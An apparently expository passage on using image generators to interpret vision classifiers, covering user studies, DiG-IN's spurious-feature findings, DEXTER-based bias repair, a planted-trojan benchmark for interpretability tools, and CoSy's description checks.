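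All the raters found EnergyDPS clearest, and people scored it almost a full point higher than the other methods. Its lead in agreement was smaller, with disagreement 14% lower than for MACO and 5% lower than for DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues call this a pilot study, and only four people took part. The comparison also left out dataset examples, which had worked better than synthetic images in the 2020 and 2023 prediction experiments.

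The main limitation is that the raters never had to predict anything about the unit. If someone shuffled the picture sets so that each feature received pictures made for another, the raters would give the same clarity scores and agree with one another just as much, because they judge only the pictures. In a prediction test, accuracy would fall to about chance. A high rating therefore shows that a set of pictures has a recognisable theme, but not that the theme activates the unit.

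The difference matters especially for generators, because they can add a theme that the feature doesn't respond to. Suppose that a feature responds to crossed wires, and the diffusion model draws them as the strings of tennis rackets in all four pictures. Every rater might write "tennis racket" and give a 4. If the raters then had to choose which of two photographs activates the feature, a wire fence or a racket in a solid case, they would probably choose the racket, even though the case hides its strings.

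Synthetic images can also be more useful than they seem. Participants in the 2020 experiments rated them as neither intuitive nor unintuitive on average, even though the images clearly improved their predictions.

A small addition to the EnergyDPS study would make it much more informative. The raters had already written descriptions, so the researchers could give these to new participants and ask them to choose between photographs with high and low activations. This would test whether the descriptions were right, not just whether the raters agreed.

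DiG-IN's user study has a similar limitation. Augustin and colleagues changed photographs until a classifier assigned them to a different class, for example turning one breed of dog into another. They asked 30 people to compare the results with those of an older diffusion method. Participants found the new images realistic 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the older ones, and preferred the new method in 60% of comparisons and the older one in 18%. They also judged whether the images showed meaningful features of the new class, but they could only judge this from their own idea of the class, so an image that revealed the classifier was relying on something else might get a low rating.

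### Finding spurious features with DiG-IN

Success is easier to define for debugging, where someone should be able to use the images to find a real fault in the network. One common fault is that the network relies on a spurious feature, such as the background behind an object.

Augustin and colleagues examined neurons in an ImageNet classifier that earlier researchers had labelled "core" or "spurious", depending on whether they responded to the object or its surroundings. They used DiG-IN to raise and lower each neuron's activation in a real photograph while mostly preserving the object. For a neuron labelled as spurious for "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. For "prairie chicken", the same happened with dry grass. In both cases, the classifier's confidence in the class also changed greatly, although the animal hardly changed.

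An older technique that optimised the image without a diffusion model activated these neurons even more. However, its images usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class, and they consisted mostly of artificial patterns that would not have led anyone to suspect sand.

To put a number on the difference between core and spurious neurons, Augustin and colleagues used a heat map $H$ of the image areas that contributed to the neuron's activation, scaled so that its values added up to 1. A segmentation network produced a mask $M$, with a value of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The share of the activation that came from the background was then

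$$\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,(1-M_{ij}).$$

| Class | Neuron | Earlier label | Share from the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 870 | spurious | 0.86 |
| American alligator | 341 | spurious | 0.83 |
| Prairie chicken | 565 | spurious | 0.82 |
| Great white shark | 1697 | spurious | 0.77 |
| Fiddler crab | 952 | core | 0.50 |
| Prairie chicken | 1297 | core | 0.44 |
| Koala | 1571 | core | 0.33 |
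| Leonberg (a dog breed) | 1065 | core | 0.31 |

The two groups don't overlap, but there are only eight neurons. The method raises the scores, because DiG-IN mostly has to change the background to affect the activation, even for a core neuron. This may be why half of the activation for one of the core "fiddler crab" neurons came from outside the crab. The earlier labels came partly from people looking at heat maps, so the two methods are not fully independent. The measurement covers only generated pictures, and heat maps of the original photographs might separate the groups just as well. Even then, the generated pictures would help show what in the background matters.

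In an earlier study, Augustin and colleagues had found a direction in the classifier's last layer that seemed to let the background alone trigger the label "great white shark". They used DiG-IN to alter pictures of other classes so that they activated this direction more. In a picture of a fireboat and one of an alligator, the surface of the water changed, and the classifier then labelled both as great white sharks. The fireboat and the alligator were still visible, and neither picture contained any part of a shark.

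#### Checking the faults on real photographs

The classifier might have responded to some detail of how the diffusion model draws water. The way to rule this out is to look for the same mistake on real photographs, which Augustin and colleagues did for another network. This was a CLIP classifier that labels an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. They searched for images to which it gave a class high confidence while an ordinary ImageNet classifier gave the same class low confidence. The search turned up several mistakes that seemed to come from the wording of the labels:

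- CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron".
- It labelled a stone bridge as "steel arch bridge".
- It labelled a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon".
- It labelled the words "space bar" against a background of outer space as "space bar", the keyboard key.

The researchers then searched a large online collection for real images that fitted these descriptions, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. They also found that CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. This is good evidence that generated images can help with debugging, because a mistake found on real images counts even if the generator was biased.

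Some of these findings didn't require a generator. A table of CLIP's errors on the validation photographs would also have shown the confusion between viaducts and steel arch bridges. The search is more useful for mistakes like "space bar", because ordinary photographs of keyboards probably wouldn't trigger them.

### Finding biases with DEXTER

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the words found by DEXTER, which searches for prompts made of real words, could help repair a biased classifier. They used two standard image datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and few of the blonde people are men.

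They used DEXTER's words in four steps:

1. Find words whose generated pictures activate each class.
2. Use CLIP to measure how well each image in the dataset matches these words.
3. Put the images that match well into one group and the rest into another.
4. Train a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which focuses on whichever group has the highest error.

The measure of success is the new classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The table compares DEXTER with ordinary training, DRO using the correct groups, and two methods that find groups from the training data, B2T and LADDER. B2T looks for keywords in captions of misclassified images, and LADDER uses a language model to suggest biases from images that the classifier is unsure about.

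| Method | CelebA: worst group / average | Waterbirds: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% / 94.9% | 62.6% / 97.3% |
| DRO with the correct groups | 90.0% / 93.3% | 89.9% / 91.5% |
| LADDER | 89.2% / 89.8% | 92.4% / 93.1% |
| B2T | 90.4% / 93.2% | 90.7% / 92.1% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% / 91.7% | 90.5% / 92.0% |

Using DEXTER's words to form the groups for DRO removed most of the gap between worst-group and average accuracy. DEXTER has the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but its lead over B2T is 0.9 percentage points, equal to the uncertainty reported for B2T. On Waterbirds, it scores slightly below both B2T and LADDER. DRO does well with any sensible grouping, so these results are better evidence of whether a method finds roughly the right bias than of how precisely it describes that bias.

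DEXTER's main advantage is that it finds its words without any training images, but the repair still needs those images, to sort them into groups and to train the new classifier.

The CelebA result also shows that an incomplete description can be useful for debugging. DEXTER's words for the blonde class don't mention hair, but they include "woman", and sorting photographs by how well they match that word should separate women from men, the division that matters for this bias.

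#### Written reports on a known bias

In another experiment, Carnemolla and colleagues deliberately biased one of two classifiers trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and the other on data with more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one. DEXTER then produced a written report on each class of each classifier.

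People who knew about the biases in the training data gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and clarity. Reports on the biased classifier scored 4.2 for the younger group and 4.1 for the older one, while those on the balanced classifier scored 3.9 for both.

These scores are good, but the raters already knew the answer. A stricter test would give the reports to new readers who don't know it and ask them which classifier was biased and in which direction. Someone looking for an unknown bias would not know the answer either.

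The researchers also compared DEXTER's reports with reports written in the same way from real training images. The average score for similarity in meaning was 0.90. It is hard to tell how good this is, because the same language model wrote both sets of reports from captions of faces, so even reports on different classifiers might be very similar. The similarity between reports on the biased and balanced classifiers would be a useful baseline.

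### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's faults, so it is hard to know how many a method has missed. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) avoids this problem by deliberately planting trojans, which are faults that make a network behave in a chosen way whenever a particular trigger appears in the image. For example, a network might label any photograph containing a certain sticker "goose" but otherwise work normally. The researchers know each trigger, so they can measure how well a tool helps people discover it.

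The benchmark contains 12 trojans of three types. It tests seven existing tools that synthesise images and 16 methods that highlight the parts of a given image that affected the network's output. The highlighting methods did poorly even when given images containing the triggers. The synthesis tools did better despite not having such images, but the paper concludes that they still have much room for improvement. It also introduces two new methods that build on the most successful synthesis technique.

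The advantage of synthesis makes sense because a heat map can only highlight a trigger in an image that already contains it, and the owner of a trojaned network may not have such an image. A search for images that activate the "goose" output could find the sticker even if no one knows it exists.

A generator might make this easier or harder, depending on the trigger. It can clearly draw a recognisable object, such as a fork. But if the trigger is an arbitrary pattern of coloured squares, a generator trained on photographs may be unable to produce it, or may turn it into something familiar, like a patchwork quilt. Searching over pixels could then give a less attractive image that is closer to the trigger.

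Even a perfect score would not guarantee success with ordinary faults. A planted trojan makes the network respond reliably to one distinct trigger, whereas a network that has learned to associate crabs with sand may respond to many kinds of sand, and only when other evidence is weak. Planted flaws are therefore most useful for showing that a tool doesn't work. If people can't identify a strong, simple trigger from the tool's images, they are unlikely to do better with a subtle one.

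### Testing a description by generating images from it

All these methods start with a unit and produce images, whereas CoSy (2024) starts with a text description of a unit. It uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the description, then checks whether the unit responds to them. If a neuron is correctly described as detecting lawn mowers, generated pictures of lawn mowers should activate it more than unrelated images do. Researchers don't have to collect labelled photographs of whatever the description mentions, and they can compare several descriptions of the same unit by generating pictures from each.

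A description may score poorly because it is wrong or because the generator didn't draw what was described, as when Stable Diffusion drew a person instead of a Clumber spaniel. Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 for Clumbers and 1 for everything else, and the generator draws a Clumber in only two of ten pictures. The average activation is then 2.6, and a generated picture has only a 60% chance of activating the unit more than an unrelated one, counting ties as half, so the description would score poorly even though it is exactly right.

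The description may also be correct but too general. Neuron 494 in DiG-IN's tests responds to a particular kind of water, but pictures generated from the word "water" alone activated it only weakly. Someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with water.

The unit may instead depend on something that generated pictures lack, such as the grain of a real photograph. Or the generator may draw the right thing at an unusual size or angle, or in a style the unit doesn't respond to.

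A few checks can help tell these cases apart. A person can look at the pictures and set aside those that don't match the description. For the Clumber unit, this would leave two pictures with an activation of 9, which would support the description. If the pictures match but the activation is still low, they can try a more specific description, and then real photographs that fit it. If matching photographs don't activate the unit either, the description is probably wrong.

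A good score also needs checking, because a wrong description can score well. If a unit responds to grass but someone describes it as responding to lawn mowers, the generated images of mowers will probably include grass, which will activate the unit strongly. Removing only the mower, and then only the grass, would reveal the mistake.
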